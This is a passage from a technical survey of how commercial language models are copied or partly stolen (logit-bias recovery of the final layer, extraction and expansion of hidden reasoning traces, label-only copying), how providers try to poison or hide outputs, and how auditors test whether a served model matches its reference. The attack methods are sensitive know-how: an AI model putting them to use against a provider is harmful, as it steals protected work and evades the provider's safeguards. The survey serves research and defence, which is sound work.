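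Chen and colleagues report better protection than earlier defences, with a relatively small loss of accuracy. However, they assume that the copier trains on the full set of probabilities. A copier can instead use only the top label, which is still correct in the cat example with α at 0.3.

Labels alone are enough to make a good copy. In *Attackers Can Do Better*, Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2025) attacked classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories. Their best target was 97.1 percent accurate. A copy made with 45,000 queries that returned only labels was 96.5 percent accurate when the copier had the original training images, and 91.4 percent accurate when the copier had a different collection of similar images. Copiers with no photographs sent 10,000 computer-generated images chosen to be informative, and their copies were 75 to 79 percent accurate.

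Oliynyk and colleagues then tested two defences that change about 1 percent of labels, one by perturbing the input image and the other by perturbing the output. In most cases the copy lost no more than 1 percent in performance. They conclude that no current proactive defence protects image classifiers against label-only copying. That conclusion is broader than their experiments support, because they did not test prediction poisoning, adaptive misinformation or QUEEN. Adaptive misinformation changes labels, and it should hurt a copier who sends unusual images. But the copier who reached 91.4 percent sent ordinary pictures of the right categories, which a detector of unusual inputs should let through.

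### Recovering and disguising the last layer

A language model's logits, often around 100,000 at each step, contain information about the model's structure. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) used them to recover exact internal details of commercial models for the first time.

Their attack targets the model's last step, which turns a list of h internal numbers into one logit for each of the l tokens in the vocabulary:

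z = W·g(p)

Here g(p) is the list of internal numbers that the model computes for prompt p, and W is a fixed matrix with l rows and h columns. The number h is the model's width, usually a few thousand, which is much smaller than l. Every set of logits is therefore a weighted sum of W's h columns. Once an attacker has collected logits for h random prompts, each new set is a combination of earlier ones, so counting the independent sets reveals the width. For Pythia-1.4B, an open model with a width of 2,048, the count was 2,047. The same calculation recovers W, apart from an unknown h-by-h transformation.

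Commercial services didn't return full logits, but some returned the top few logprobs and let users add a bias to any token's logit, which was enough to recover the rest. In the earlier example, "safe", "stable" and "sound" had logits of 2, 1 and 0. Suppose the service lists only the top two words, which hides "sound". The attacker adds a bias of 5 to "sound" and gets logprobs of −0.07 for "sound" and −3.07 for "safe". The difference is 3, and subtracting the bias gives −2, so the logit of "sound" is 2 below that of "safe". Repeating this across the vocabulary reconstructs all the logits, up to a constant that makes no difference.

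With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues attacked five of its models. For under $20 in total, they recovered the whole final layer of two older models, ada and babbage, and found that their widths were 1,024 and 2,048. They also recovered the widths of two versions of GPT-3.5, for up to $200 and $800, and OpenAI confirmed those widths. They did not extract the final layers of the GPT-3.5 models but estimated that doing so would cost $2,000 to $8,000. The final layer is a small part of a model, and they saw no obvious way to extend the attack to deeper layers, so what they obtained was not enough to run a copy of GPT-3.5.

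A provider can defend the interface by removing the bias setting, replacing it with a list of forbidden tokens, or refusing requests that use bias and logprobs together. Withholding logprobs alone only increases the number of queries the attack needs. An attacker who can still set biases can raise and lower them until the top token changes, which takes about 3.7 queries per logit, compared with a quarter of a query for the best attack with logprobs. Removing the bias setting stops the attack, but customers also use the setting for legitimate purposes, such as forcing an answer into a required format.

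Adding enough noise to the logits can also prevent the attack, but the outputs become less useful as the noise grows. If the service drew fresh noise for every query, an attacker could send the same prompt a hundred times and average the outputs, which would shrink the noise to a tenth. The noise that Carlini and colleagues tested therefore stays the same whenever a prompt is repeated. In their preliminary experiments, more noise produced a less accurate copy of the layer. Quantization, which compresses a model by storing its weights with fewer digits, also introduces noise, but not enough to prevent the attack in their tests. They recovered the same width from an open Llama model at 16, 8 and 4 bits, so a verifier could not use the width to detect this kind of compression.

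A more deceptive defence makes the model look wider than it is. The developer adds extra columns to W, at right angles to the real ones, and feeds them random numbers each time the model runs. The columns have to be small enough to leave the predictions essentially unchanged but large enough to look like part of the model. Carlini and colleagues used this method to make GPT-2 small, which is 768 wide, appear to be 1,024 wide. An attacker would record the wrong width, and a verifier comparing exact logits would see small random differences from her reference.

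OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces after learning of the attack, to prevent it or make it more expensive. OpenAI had already stopped users from combining logprobs with a setting that repeated the prompt, a combination that had let them read logprobs for their own text. The 2025 survey by Cai and colleagues showed that some interfaces still offered logprobs. The largest developers now withhold their models' reasoning more consistently than anything else.

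### Poisoned reasoning traces

Many current models write out a long series of intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. Traces make excellent training data because they show a student model how to reach an answer as well as the answer itself. *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the provider let customers see the trace but choose its words so that a student model learns badly from it.

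The developer starts with a proxy for the unknown student, as in the fingerprints that Xu and colleagues later derived from this method, and a loss ℓ that measures how badly the proxy does on some task, such as school mathematics. For each possible next token, the ideal penalty on the copier would be the amount by which one training step on that token raises ℓ. Calculating this separately for every token in the vocabulary would be far too slow, so Savani and colleagues use an approximation:

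Δ(i) = [log p(i; θ + ε∇ℓ) − log p(i; θ)]/ε

In this formula, θ is the proxy's weights, ∇ℓ is the direction in weight space that makes the proxy worse fastest, and ε is a small number. The developer thus keeps two versions of the proxy, the original and one made slightly worse. A token that the worse version likes better than the original does is bad training material, and it gets a positive Δ. The teacher then samples its next token with probabilities proportional to:

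exp(log p(i; teacher)/T + λ·Δ(i))

T is the temperature, and λ sets the strength of the poison. If ε is 0.0001 and λ is 0.0025, a token whose logprob is 0.04 higher in the worsened proxy has a Δ of 400, which adds 1 to its score and multiplies its weight by about 2.7. This can easily change which token is chosen when the candidates are close, but usually not when one token was almost certain.

In the experiments, a 7-billion-parameter teacher from DeepSeek produced traces for a 3-billion-parameter Llama student, with a Qwen model as the proxy. At one setting, the teacher still got 70 percent of its answers right, while the student ended up worse than if it had never trained on the traces. Raising the temperature enough to do the same damage would reduce the teacher's accuracy to 20 percent. Because the proxy and student came from different model families, the result shows that the developer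 doesn't need to guess exactly which student model will be trained.

As teacher accuracy falls, the traces degrade to a point that paying customers could reasonably find unacceptable. At 82 percent accuracy, a solution about a girl saving for a wallet is readable apart from occasional intrusions, such as calling her "Stingy Betty". At 71 percent, a trace about a painter's sales repeats the word "fiber" many times and includes a statement that the model is not designed to help with sales calculations, but it then solves the problem correctly.

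Hartman, Choraria and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding in Plain Sight*, found the same problem when they compared antidistillation sampling with their own method. On average, about 59 percent of a poisoned trace had no semantic content. On a hard mathematics benchmark, the mildest setting they report lowered the teacher's accuracy by less than one percentage point, but on easier school problems it lowered accuracy from 88.9 to 38.6 percent. A copier can also detect and discard such text. The student's performance clearly improved when the copier asked each question several times and filtered out the repetitive answers.

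In defensive output generation, or DOGe, the developer retrains the teacher's last layer so that its outputs are harder to learn from. In the example that Hartman and colleagues show, a calculation about savings includes the out-of-place phrase "savings account vertical straight line". They didn't include DOGe in their experiments, arguing that retraining on a few benchmarks would make the model forget other skills. That worry is reasonable, but they designed a rival method. DOGe complicates verification because the served weights differ from the original ones.

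Their own method, Thought Anchor Removals (TARS), deletes sentences from the teacher's trace after the teacher has finished. It relies on earlier research which found that a few sentences in a trace, called thought anchors, have an outsized influence on the rest. Many are remarks such as "Wait, I made a mistake" or statements of a plan. To find them, the developer looks inside the teacher for components that repeatedly refer to the same few earlier sentences, and scores each sentence by how much of this attention it gets. TARS then removes up to k sentences, starting with expressions of uncertainty, then plans, then self-checks. It never removes the statement of the problem or the final answer.

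Students trained on the shortened traces did worse, and their performance fell further as the software deleted more sentences. Asking each question four times and keeping the longest answer did not help the copier. The teacher's measured accuracy on the hard benchmark stayed at 54.7 percent however much the software deleted, because the software is designed to leave the final answers unchanged. This accuracy does not measure whether the explanation still makes sense.

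TARS hides well at low strength, but its stronger settings are too noticeable to be called undetectable. A language model acting as judge rated the original traces 4.62 for coherence, fluency and completeness. The rating fell to 4.34 with five sentences removed and to 2.56 with thirty removed, below the 2.97 for the heaviest antidistillation sampling. Perplexity, a measure of how poorly another model predicts a text, rose by 24 percent with five deletions and nearly tripled with thirty, whereas antidistillation sampling raised it by 7 percent at most. On the easier school problems, where traces are shorter, thirty deletions lowered the judge's rating to 1.06.

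### What reinforcement learning does to the poison

All of these tests measured the student immediately after distillation, but a serious competitor would keep training it. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, September 2026) examines what happens to the poison after further training.

In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at problems whose answers a program can check, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Javaheri and colleagues first showed why a copier would want both distillation and reinforcement learning. They tested Qwen, Llama and Gemma models on three sets of mathematics problems. With one exception, reinforcement learning alone beat distillation alone. Distillation followed by reinforcement learning did best in the models small enough for them to try both. A 3-billion-parameter Llama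 model averaged 2.2 percent before training, 19.8 percent after distillation, 24.3 percent after reinforcement learning and 30.5 percent after both.

They then distilled a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen teacher into a 0.5-billion-parameter student, using antidistillation sampling at three strengths. The low setting reduced the teacher's performance by 10 percent relative to normal, the mild one by 30 percent and the high one by 86 percent. They thought even the low setting was probably too damaging for a real product.

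Right after distillation, the defence appeared to work, since the poisoned students did worse than the unpoisoned one. After reinforcement learning, the students with low and mild poisoning had almost caught up. They also did better than a student trained with reinforcement learning alone, so the poisoned traces had still helped the copier. Only high poisoning did lasting damage, which Javaheri and colleagues attribute to the student having learned from a very bad teacher.

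This experiment leaves little room for poisoning to show an effect, because even without it, distillation raised the student's final average only from 40.3 to 41.6 percent, and from 36.9 to 40.2 percent on Minerva, one of the harder problem sets. Poisoning might do more harm to a larger student that gains more from its teacher. But the result fits the paper's other findings that distillation increased the number of problems a model could solve at least once in many attempts, while reinforcement learning made it solve them more reliably. If poisoned traces mainly make a student less reliable but still teach it useful methods, later training can repair the damage.

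The finding covers antidistillation sampling but not DOGe or TARS, which the experiments did not include. Hartman and colleagues also did not test their student models after subsequent reinforcement learning, so it is unclear whether deleting thought anchors has a lasting effect.

### Summarised and hidden reasoning

In practice, major developers use a simpler defence. The interfaces for GPT, Claude and Gemini models return the full final answer but only a summary of the reasoning. This keeps the text readable and the answers accurate, and it reduces the risk of revealing passwords or access keys that a model has memorised. However, a verifier cannot compare the hidden reasoning steps with those of her reference model.

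Javaheri and colleagues tested whether summaries protect the reasoning. They gave each summary and final answer to a weak model, which they call an expander, and asked it to write out a full chain of steps. This chain only has to be about as useful for training as the hidden trace, even if the two differ, and working out a solution is much easier given the main steps and the answer.

They began with an open teacher, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, so that they could compare the results with training on the real traces. The student was the 3-billion-parameter Llama model, and the expander was another of the same size. Right after distillation, the student trained on expanded summaries did worse than the one trained on full traces. After reinforcement learning, the gap essentially disappeared on the two harder problem sets, but on the easier set, students trained on expanded summaries sometimes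 forgot more. This is better evidence than the poisoning experiment, because distillation from full traces had improved this student's final average by about six percentage points.

The attack also worked on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini. As a baseline, the researchers extracted the full hidden traces from both models with a separate attack. It uses a weaker model from the same family to read out the encrypted reasoning that the interface returns. Students trained on expanded summaries performed about as well as students trained on the full traces. The researchers had no such baseline for Gemini Flash 3.6 because Google had already blocked the extraction attack on Gemini. They told all three companies about the results before publishing.

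These experiments covered only mathematics and students with at most 3 billion parameters, and the targets were not the companies' strongest models. A competitor's student would be far larger, and the details that summaries leave out could matter more to it. Even so, Javaheri and colleagues make a convincing general argument that a response with enough information to reconstruct the approximate reasoning will probably teach that reasoning to a student. Removing more information also hurts honest users, such as a mathematician who needs every step of a proof.

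They see more promise in analysing many queries together, which can reveal a pattern that no single query shows. This is difficult during an attack because copiers spread their requests over many accounts. Refusing all queries on a subject can also work where the trade-off is acceptable. Anthropic's safeguards stop Claude Fable 5 from answering cybersecurity queries, and reportedly prevented a rival from distilling the model's cybersecurity skills.

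### Traps and decoys

A developer can also try to make a suspected copier waste queries. *Let Them Steal* (Dai and Dong, 2026) describes a defence called Knowledge Trap, which steers suspected copiers towards true but useless facts. It starts with about 1,500 obsolete or marginal topics in a field, such as the theory of the four humours in medicine, and links each one to three others. When the service suspects a user, it adds a sentence mentioning one of these topics to its normal answer. A copier whose software picks new questions from earlier answers will ask about that topic, receive an answer that mentions more useless topics, and gradually use up its query budget.

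The service uses a crude score to judge whether a query is suspicious. Every query starts at 0.20. A length of eight tokens or more adds 0.15, words such as "define" and "explain" add at most 0.15, and continued querying in the same session adds at most 0.35. When the score exceeds 0.6, the service starts adding its sentences. A verifier who sent a long series of ordinary questions would therefore eventually cross the threshold, even without using those words.

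Dai and Dong tested the trap on medical, financial and legal questions, with GPT-4.1 as the target and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model as the copy. The trap reduced the copy's agreement with the target by 6.2 percent on average without lowering accuracy for legitimate users. This benefit is modest, and copiers can weaken it by splitting their queries over several sessions or by choosing questions independently of earlier answers.

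Source code for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, became public in March 2026 and contained a flag for decoy tools, which are fake entries in the list of functions the model can call. A student model trained on sessions recorded with these decoys would be trained partly on functions that don't exist.

The exposed code is the client, which runs on the customer's computer. It shows that Anthropic built support for decoys into its software. The model runs on Anthropic's servers, and the client code doesn't show whether those servers ever inserted decoys, which accounts they chose, or whether the decoys hindered any copier. If the servers did insert decoys, the served model would receive a different prompt from the one a verifier gives her reference model, and its answers could differ even with identical weights.

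### The measures compared

The table shows what each measure changes and when. "Constant" means the same rule applies to every query, "random" means chance determines the change, and "triggered" means the change depends on the query or the user's earlier queries.

| Measure | What it changes | When it applies | Evidence that it hinders copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction poisoning | Category probabilities | Constant | Moderate against copiers who use probabilities; weak against label-only copying while the top label survives |
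| Adaptive misinformation | Whole answers to unusual inputs | Triggered | Strong in its designers' image tests, if the copier lacks ordinary images |
| QUEEN | Category probabilities | Constant blurring; reversal triggered by accumulated queries | Positive in its designers' image tests, which assume the copier uses probabilities |
| Logit noise | Logits | Random, but fixed for each prompt in the tests | Preliminary; protects the final layer at a cost in usefulness |
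| False width | Logits, very slightly | Random | One demonstration, on GPT-2 small |
| Limits on logprobs and logit bias | What the interface accepts and returns | Constant | Strong against recovery of the final layer; does not stop training on text |
| Antidistillation sampling | Token probabilities in reasoning and answers | Constant | Weak; low and mild poisoning stopped mattering after reinforcement learning |
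| DOGe | Weights of the last layer | Constant | Uncertain; visible damage to the text, and no test here after reinforcement learning |
| TARS | Sentences in the reasoning trace | Constant | Moderate straight after distillation; untested after reinforcement learning |
| Summarised reasoning | The visible reasoning | Constant | Weak for mathematics and small students; expanded summaries taught about as much as full traces |
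| Knowledge Trap | Extra sentences in answers, and the topics a copier pursues | Triggered | Modest; 6.2 percent less agreement on average |
| Decoy tools in Claude Code | The list of functions in the prompt | Unknown | None from the client code |

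## Comparing a served model with its reference, and the false alarms protection causes

A verifier can turn off random sampling, send the same prompts to the service and to her own copy of the model, and check whether the answers match. Cai and colleagues tried this with 100 chat prompts and two open models, Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B, using greedy decoding, in which the software always picks the most likely token. The answers from commercial services never exactly matched those from the local copies.

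The mismatches probably come from rounding and from differences in the providers' software. A chip rounds as it calculates, so a total depends slightly on the order in which it adds the numbers. That order can vary with the hardware, the software and the number of other requests in progress. If two tokens have almost equal logits, a tiny difference can change which one ranks higher, and the two answers then continue from different tokens.

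Logprobs vary for the same reasons. Cai and colleagues found that the same text got slightly different logprobs on two types of chip and in two software packages, starting with the first few tokens. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) repeatedly sent GPT-4.1 the prompt "x" over two weeks, and each token's logprob fluctuated around a steady average.

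A usable test therefore has to compare averages or whole distributions, and ask whether the gap is larger than two honest copies would show.

### Model Equality Testing

The best-known test for text was developed by Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*. The verifier collects several answers to each of a few dozen prompts, from both the service and her reference. She then measures how far apart the two collections are with a statistic called the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD:

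MMD = E[k(r, r′)] + E[k(s, s′)] − 2·E[k(r, s)]

Here r and r′ are two reference answers to the same prompt, s and s′ are two served answers, and E is the average over such pairs. The kernel k measures how similar two answers are. Gao and colleagues mostly use a Hamming kernel, which counts the positions at which both answers have the same token. If the two sources are identical, a served answer resembles a reference answer as much, on average, as two reference answers resemble each other, and the MMD is zero.

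For example, an evaluator might compare one-word answers to "The bridge is" from its own copy of the model and from the watermarked service. Two answers from the copy match 51 percent of the time, two from the service match 44 percent of the time, and an answer from the copy matches one from the service 43 percent of the time. The MMD is the sum of the first two rates minus twice the third, or 0.51 + 0.44 − 2 × 0.43 = 0.09.

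Chance alone also produces small gaps, so the verifier needs a p-value. She draws two sets of answers from her own reference, computes the MMD between them, and repeats this a thousand times. The p-value is the share of these MMDs that are at least as large as the MMD between the service's answers and the reference's. If running the reference that often takes too much compute, she can pool the answers she already has from the service and the reference, repeatedly shuffle them into two groups, and use the MMDs between those groups.

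The choice of kernel affects both which differences the test can detect and how many samples it needs. A kernel that counts only identical answers would detect any difference given enough samples, but two 50-token answers are almost never identical. The Hamming kernel needs far fewer samples because it also counts partial matches, but it can miss some differences completely. Its result depends only on how often each token appears at each position, so it can't distinguish two services that have the same token frequencies at every position but combine the tokens differently.

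The sampling settings of the served model and the reference also have to match. When Gao and colleagues sampled the same model at a temperature of 0.5 or 1.5 instead of 1, the test flagged it at least 97 percent of the time. Hidden formatting can also cause false alarms, because services insert each prompt into a template before passing it to the model. The standard Llama-3.1 template included the current date, but the prompt token counts that services reported matched the older Llama-3 template, so Gao and colleagues used the older template for their reference.

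### How often the test flags a watermark

Gao and colleagues ran their test on models they had altered themselves, compressing some and adding a red-green watermark to others (δ = 2.5, hashing one preceding token). The prompts were 25 fragments of Wikipedia articles in five languages, which the models continued for up to 50 tokens each. With an average of ten answers per prompt and a false alarm rate set at 5 percent, the test's median power across alterations was 77.4 percent.

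The appendix gives separate figures for the watermark. The table shows how often the test flagged each version, in percent.

| Model | Red-green watermark | 4-bit compression | 8-bit compression | Unaltered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 100 | 93 | 79 | 5 |
| Llama-3 70B | 97 | 100 | 100 | 7 |
| Phi-3 Mini | 75 | 63 | 24 | 6 |
| Mistral 7B | 72 | 89 | 30 | 4 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 62 | 100 | 8 | 5 |
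| Llama-3.1 70B | 54 | 100 | 100 | 6 |
| OLMo 7B | 47 | 99 | 36 | 6 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 43 | 12 | 6 | 6 |

Gao and colleagues count a flagged watermark as a success because their users want to know about any undisclosed change to the outputs. For an auditor checking whether the developer is running the reviewed weights, it is a false alarm. Her test is designed to flag an honest developer 5 percent of the time, but it would flag one who uses this watermark 43 to 100 percent of the time.

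The test also ranks the alterations in the wrong order for an auditor. For Gemma-2 9B, it flagged the watermarked model 43 percent of the time, but it flagged the 8-bit compressed model no more often than the unaltered one. An auditor who made the test lenient enough to ignore the watermark could not detect the compression.

Most services return text instead of tokens, so the verifier has to compare answers character by character, which weakens the test. Across the five models tested this way, it flagged the watermark between 23 and 62 percent of the time. The weaker test raises fewer false alarms against an honest developer who uses a watermark, but this advantage disappears with more data. With 50 answers per prompt instead of ten, the rate for Llama-3 8B rose from 62 to 100 percent. Gao and colleagues estimate that an audit of that size would still cost less than $5.

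Choosing prompts that leave the model less freedom did not help much either. In token-by-token tests that appear to use Llama-3 8B, the rate was 99 percent on programming tasks, even though the next token in those tasks is often nearly certain, which might be expected to hide the watermark. The rate was 89 percent on chat prompts and 100 percent on the Wikipedia fragments.

These experiments cover only one kind of watermark. SynthID-Text, the scheme in Gemini and Claude, also biases repeated answers, so it would probably cause false alarms too. It would probably cause fewer, because the answers soon diverge into different contexts. A fixed-sampling watermark with a list of 256 starting places should cause few false alarms in tests of this size, since ten queries would produce 9.8 different answers on average, but a thousand queries would reveal the watermark.

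### Audits of commercial services

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 commercial endpoints, each offering one of four Llama models that Meta had published through one of nine providers. They used a stricter false alarm rate of 1 percent and accepted either of two standard numerical precisions as honest. They repeated each test on ten sets of answers and failed an endpoint if at least half of the repeats rejected it.

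Eleven of the 31 endpoints failed. Amazon and Perplexity each failed on all four models, Groq on two and Fireworks on one. Together AI passed every test. Liang co-founded the company, but the team did not share the work with any provider before publication.

The audit does not show why an endpoint failed, and a watermark is one possible reason. When Gao and colleagues audited their own watermarked models the same way, the tests rejected them 6 to 50 percent of the time, depending on the model. Nine of the eleven failing endpoints were rejected at least 75 percent of the time, so a watermark as strong as the ones they tested is unlikely to explain most of the failures, though a stronger one could explain some. For the two 8B models, passing was also weak evidence that an endpoint served the reference model, because the audit rejected 8-bit compressed versions at most 12 percent of the time.

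Perplexity's deviation from the reference looked more serious than a watermark. Its answers varied less, and its version of Llama-3 8B solved none of the programming tasks, while the reference solved 17 percent.

In 2025, Moonshot AI began publishing a comparison of the companies that host its open-weight model Kimi K2. The check sends the same requests to each vendor and to Moonshot's own service, then compares when the model calls an outside tool and whether it formats the call correctly. It doesn't test whether the model's output distribution is unchanged, so a watermark should affect the results only if it disrupts the tool calls.

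Ordinary benchmark scores are a poor substitute for a distribution test. Cai and colleagues found that Llama-3-70B scored 78.2 percent on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and a compressed version scored 77.8 percent. Watermarking can lower scores more than compression does. In Gao and colleagues' programming tests, the watermark cut Llama-3 8B's score from 17 to 8 percent, while 8-bit compression cut it only to 15 percent. A verifier who relied on these scores would suspect a provider that watermarked the original model more than one that substituted a compressed version.

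Two other text checks also fail to detect compression. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to tell a compressed model's writing from the original's, but the classifiers did no better than guessing. Asking a model what it is can reveal its family, but its answers about its size or compression were reliable less than 5 percent of the time.

### One answer per prompt

Model Equality Testing needs repeated answers to the same prompts, and several watermarks show up in such answers. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that sends each question to the service only once. The verifier generates many answers to the same question with her reference model and checks where the served answer falls among them.

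She orders the answers by score. At every position in an answer, the reference model ranks all possible tokens from most to least likely, and the score is the average logarithm of the ranks of the answer's tokens. An answer made entirely of top-ranked tokens scores 0, and one with many unlikely tokens scores higher. If the served answer scores higher than 70 of 100 reference answers, its percentile r is 0.7. She breaks ties at random.

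If the service runs the reference model, these percentiles should spread evenly between 0 and 1 over many prompts. The Cramér–von Mises statistic measures how far they depart from that:

ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ((2i − 1)/(2n) − r(i))²

Here n is the number of prompts and r(i) is the i-th smallest percentile. Four percentiles of 0.1, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9 give an ω² of 0.02, while 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 give 0.38. The second set suggests that the service produces less likely words than the reference does, although four prompts are too few to be sure.

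Zhu and colleagues compared their rank-based test with MMD, allowing each 100 service calls and using prompts from real conversations. They averaged each test's power over cases where the substitute handled anywhere from none to all of the traffic. For 4-bit versions of Gemma, Mistral and Llama models, the rank-based test averaged 39, 59 and 64 percent, and MMD averaged 21, 50 and 63 percent. Neither test averaged more than 16 percent against 8-bit versions.

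The two tests mostly agreed on live services, except on a Mistral model hosted by Hugging Face. MMD flagged that model every time, while the rank-based test flagged it 19 percent of the time. The service had dropped the space at the start of each answer, which shifted every character by one position. After Zhu and colleagues restored the space, MMD flagged the model only 21 percent of the time. A test that compares text position by position can therefore mistake a harmless formatting difference for a different model.

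Zhu and colleagues did not test watermarks, but the design of their test suggests that it would detect a red-green watermark given enough prompts. Even averaged over many contexts, such a watermark makes unlikely words slightly more frequent. In the earlier weather example, it raises the average log-rank from 0.43 to 0.48.

Fixed-sampling and tournament watermarks should cause far fewer false alarms, because a single answer from either is close to an ordinary sample from the model. The rank-based test is therefore the better choice for Gemini or Claude if a verifier ever gets a reference copy. It also uses ordinary, unrepeated prompts, which are less likely to make her look like someone trying to copy the model and trigger altered answers.

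### Tracking logprobs

When a service returns logprobs, the verifier can learn much more from each query. She can compare the logprobs with those from her reference model, allowing for numerical variation, or with those the service returned earlier. The second comparison needs no reference model, so customers of closed models can use it too.

Chauvin and colleagues designed logprob tracking to make this cheap. The monitor sends the prompt "x", requests one token, and records the logprobs of the most likely tokens. After repeating this N times in each of two periods, it averages each token's logprob within each period and computes:

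S = (1/n) Σ|a(i) − b(i)|

Here a(i) and b(i) are the averages for token i in the two periods, and n is the number of different tokens that appeared. If a token is missing from a response's list, the monitor substitutes the lowest logprob in that list. It then computes a p-value by shuffling the responses between the periods, as with MMD.

One token is enough because retraining or compressing a model usually changes all of its weights, which affects its predictions even on a meaningless prompt. To measure the method's sensitivity, Chauvin and colleagues made 58 altered versions of each of five open models. They fine-tuned some versions for as little as one step, and in others they added noise to the weights or removed a fraction of the weights.

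Each method's score is its AUC, the probability that a changed model gets a higher test statistic than an unchanged one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| Method | AUC | Cost of hourly checks for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Logprob tracking | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Algebra questions from MMLU | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 | $146 |

The costs assume GPT-4.1's prices. Logprob tracking could reliably detect the removal of about a thousandth of the weights, while Model Equality Testing could do so only when about half were removed. The main limitation of logprob tracking is access, since only 23 percent of the 710 endpoints that responded on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, returned logprobs.

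Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months. Because they couldn't know when a model had really changed, they flagged a suspected change only when S exceeded 1.0 and was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models, where users might expect the most stability. When they asked about earlier suspected changes, two providers declined to give details and two did not reply.

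A newly added red-green watermark could cause a change above that threshold without any change to the weights. Adding δ to the green tokens' logits raises their logprobs and lowers the red tokens' logprobs, and the sizes of these two changes add up to δ. If half the listed tokens are green, the average absolute change is δ/2, which is 1.25 for a δ of 2.5. This assumes that the service reports logprobs after applying the watermark and that the same tokens stay on the list.

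Once the watermark has been running for a while, it becomes part of the baseline, and comparisons with that baseline raise no further alarms unless the developer changes the key. A comparison with an unwatermarked reference would keep failing. Watermarks that change only the random draw should not affect either comparison, as long as the service reports the model's own logprobs.

Providers can also obstruct the method without altering any output. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens for GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, though not on its own interface. This makes each check more expensive but is a much smaller obstacle than withdrawing logprobs.

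### Detecting changes from single tokens

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, February 2026) describes a method that gets similar sensitivity from text alone. The method searches for border inputs, which are prompts where two or more tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely next token.

Suppose two tokens' logits differ by d and the rest are far behind. The probability of the leading token at temperature T is then:

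p = 1/(1 + exp(−d/T))

When two tokens are exactly tied, each appears half the time at any temperature above zero. If a small change to the model makes the gap d between their logits 0.01, the leading token's probability at a temperature of 1 rises only to 0.5025, which would take a very large sample to detect. At a temperature of 0.001, it rises to 0.99995, so the other token almost never appears.

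Exact ties should be extremely rare in theory, but limited numerical precision makes them fairly common. To find them, the monitor sends short random prompts three times each at temperature 0 and keeps any that produce more than one answer as border inputs. Chauvin and colleagues found at least one border input on 78 percent of 131 commercial endpoints.

The monitor then samples each border input 50 times for a baseline, and later sends it three more times. Three draws from two equally likely tokens are all the same a quarter of the time, so a single border input would often give a misleading result, and the standard setup averages over five border inputs.

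On altered versions of nine open models, this method reached an AUC of 0.9 at about $2.20 for a year of hourly checks. Model Equality Testing, adapted to temperature 0, reached 0.61 at the same price and 0.88 at $67. In a live trial, Chauvin and colleagues checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. Together AI's public changelog confirmed one of them: the company had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different, 14-billion-parameter model. This is direct evidence that the method can detect a real substitution, but the other seven changes remain unconfirmed.

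Switching on a red-green watermark would break many of these ties. If one of the two tied tokens is green and the other red, the watermark adds 2.5 to the green token's score, so the model always picks that token. With half the vocabulary green, this would happen for about half of the border inputs with two tied tokens. Tournament and fixed-sampling watermarks should have no effect at temperature 0, because there is no random choice for them to influence.

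Yin, Yin and colleagues (2023) had applied the same principle to image classifiers in *Decision-based iterative fragile watermarking for model integrity verification*. They adjusted ordinary images until the classifier was nearly undecided about them, so that small changes to its weights would alter the label. Adaptive misinformation, the defence that gives wrong answers when a classifier is unsure, would probably ruin this check because it would treat these images as suspicious.

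### What noise costs the verifier

Noise in reported logprobs makes real changes harder to see, and how much harder depends on whether the noise is fresh each time. Suppose a verifier wants to detect an average shift of Δ in a logprob, and each measurement has noise with a standard deviation of σ. For 80 percent power at the 5 percent level, she needs roughly this many queries on each side:

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)²σ²/Δ²

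If Δ is 0.05 and σ is 0.02, n is about 3. If the developer adds noise that raises σ to 0.2, n rises to about 250. Ten times the noise requires a hundred times as many queries. If only the service is noisy and she can run her own copy as often as she likes, about 125 queries to the service are enough.

This works because noise drawn anew for each query averages out. The noise that Carlini and colleagues tested stays the same whenever someone repeats a prompt, so averaging does not remove it.

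With noise of that kind, the verifier needs more prompts instead of more repeats. If she uses m different prompts and repeats each r times, the variance of her average is:

σ_f²/m + σ_v²/(m·r)

Here σ_f is the standard deviation of the noise fixed by the prompt, and σ_v is the standard deviation of the ordinary variation between runs. If σ_f is 0.2 and σ_v is 0.02, sending one prompt 250 times leaves a standard error of 0.2, while sending 250 different prompts once each reduces it to about 0.013.

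Repeating one prompt can even cause a false alarm if the verifier assumes that all the noise is drawn anew for each query. After 250 repeats, the standard error would seem to be about 0.001, so the fixed offset of perhaps 0.2 would look like overwhelming evidence of a different model. A monitor that compares the service's current outputs with its past outputs avoids this problem, because the offset is the same in both periods.

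Averaging over more prompts helps only if the real change tends to move the logprobs in one direction. Compression might raise some by 0.05 and lower others by as much, leaving the average unchanged. The verifier would then have to detect a small increase in the standard deviation of the gaps, from the 0.2 that noise alone produces to 0.206. This would take about 4,000 prompts, even if she knew the noise level exactly.

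### Checking the model's width

Someone with full logits can recover the model's width, which sampling does not affect. Cai and colleagues consider using this to detect substitution. The verifier collects many sets of logits, computes the collection's singular values, and finds where they suddenly drop. These values measure how much the logits vary in each independent direction.

For five of six open models, Carlini and colleagues recovered the width this way to within one. The exception was GPT-2 small, which has a published width of 768 but a measured width of 757, because it effectively uses only 757 dimensions. A verifier should therefore measure her reference the same way and not rely on the published width.

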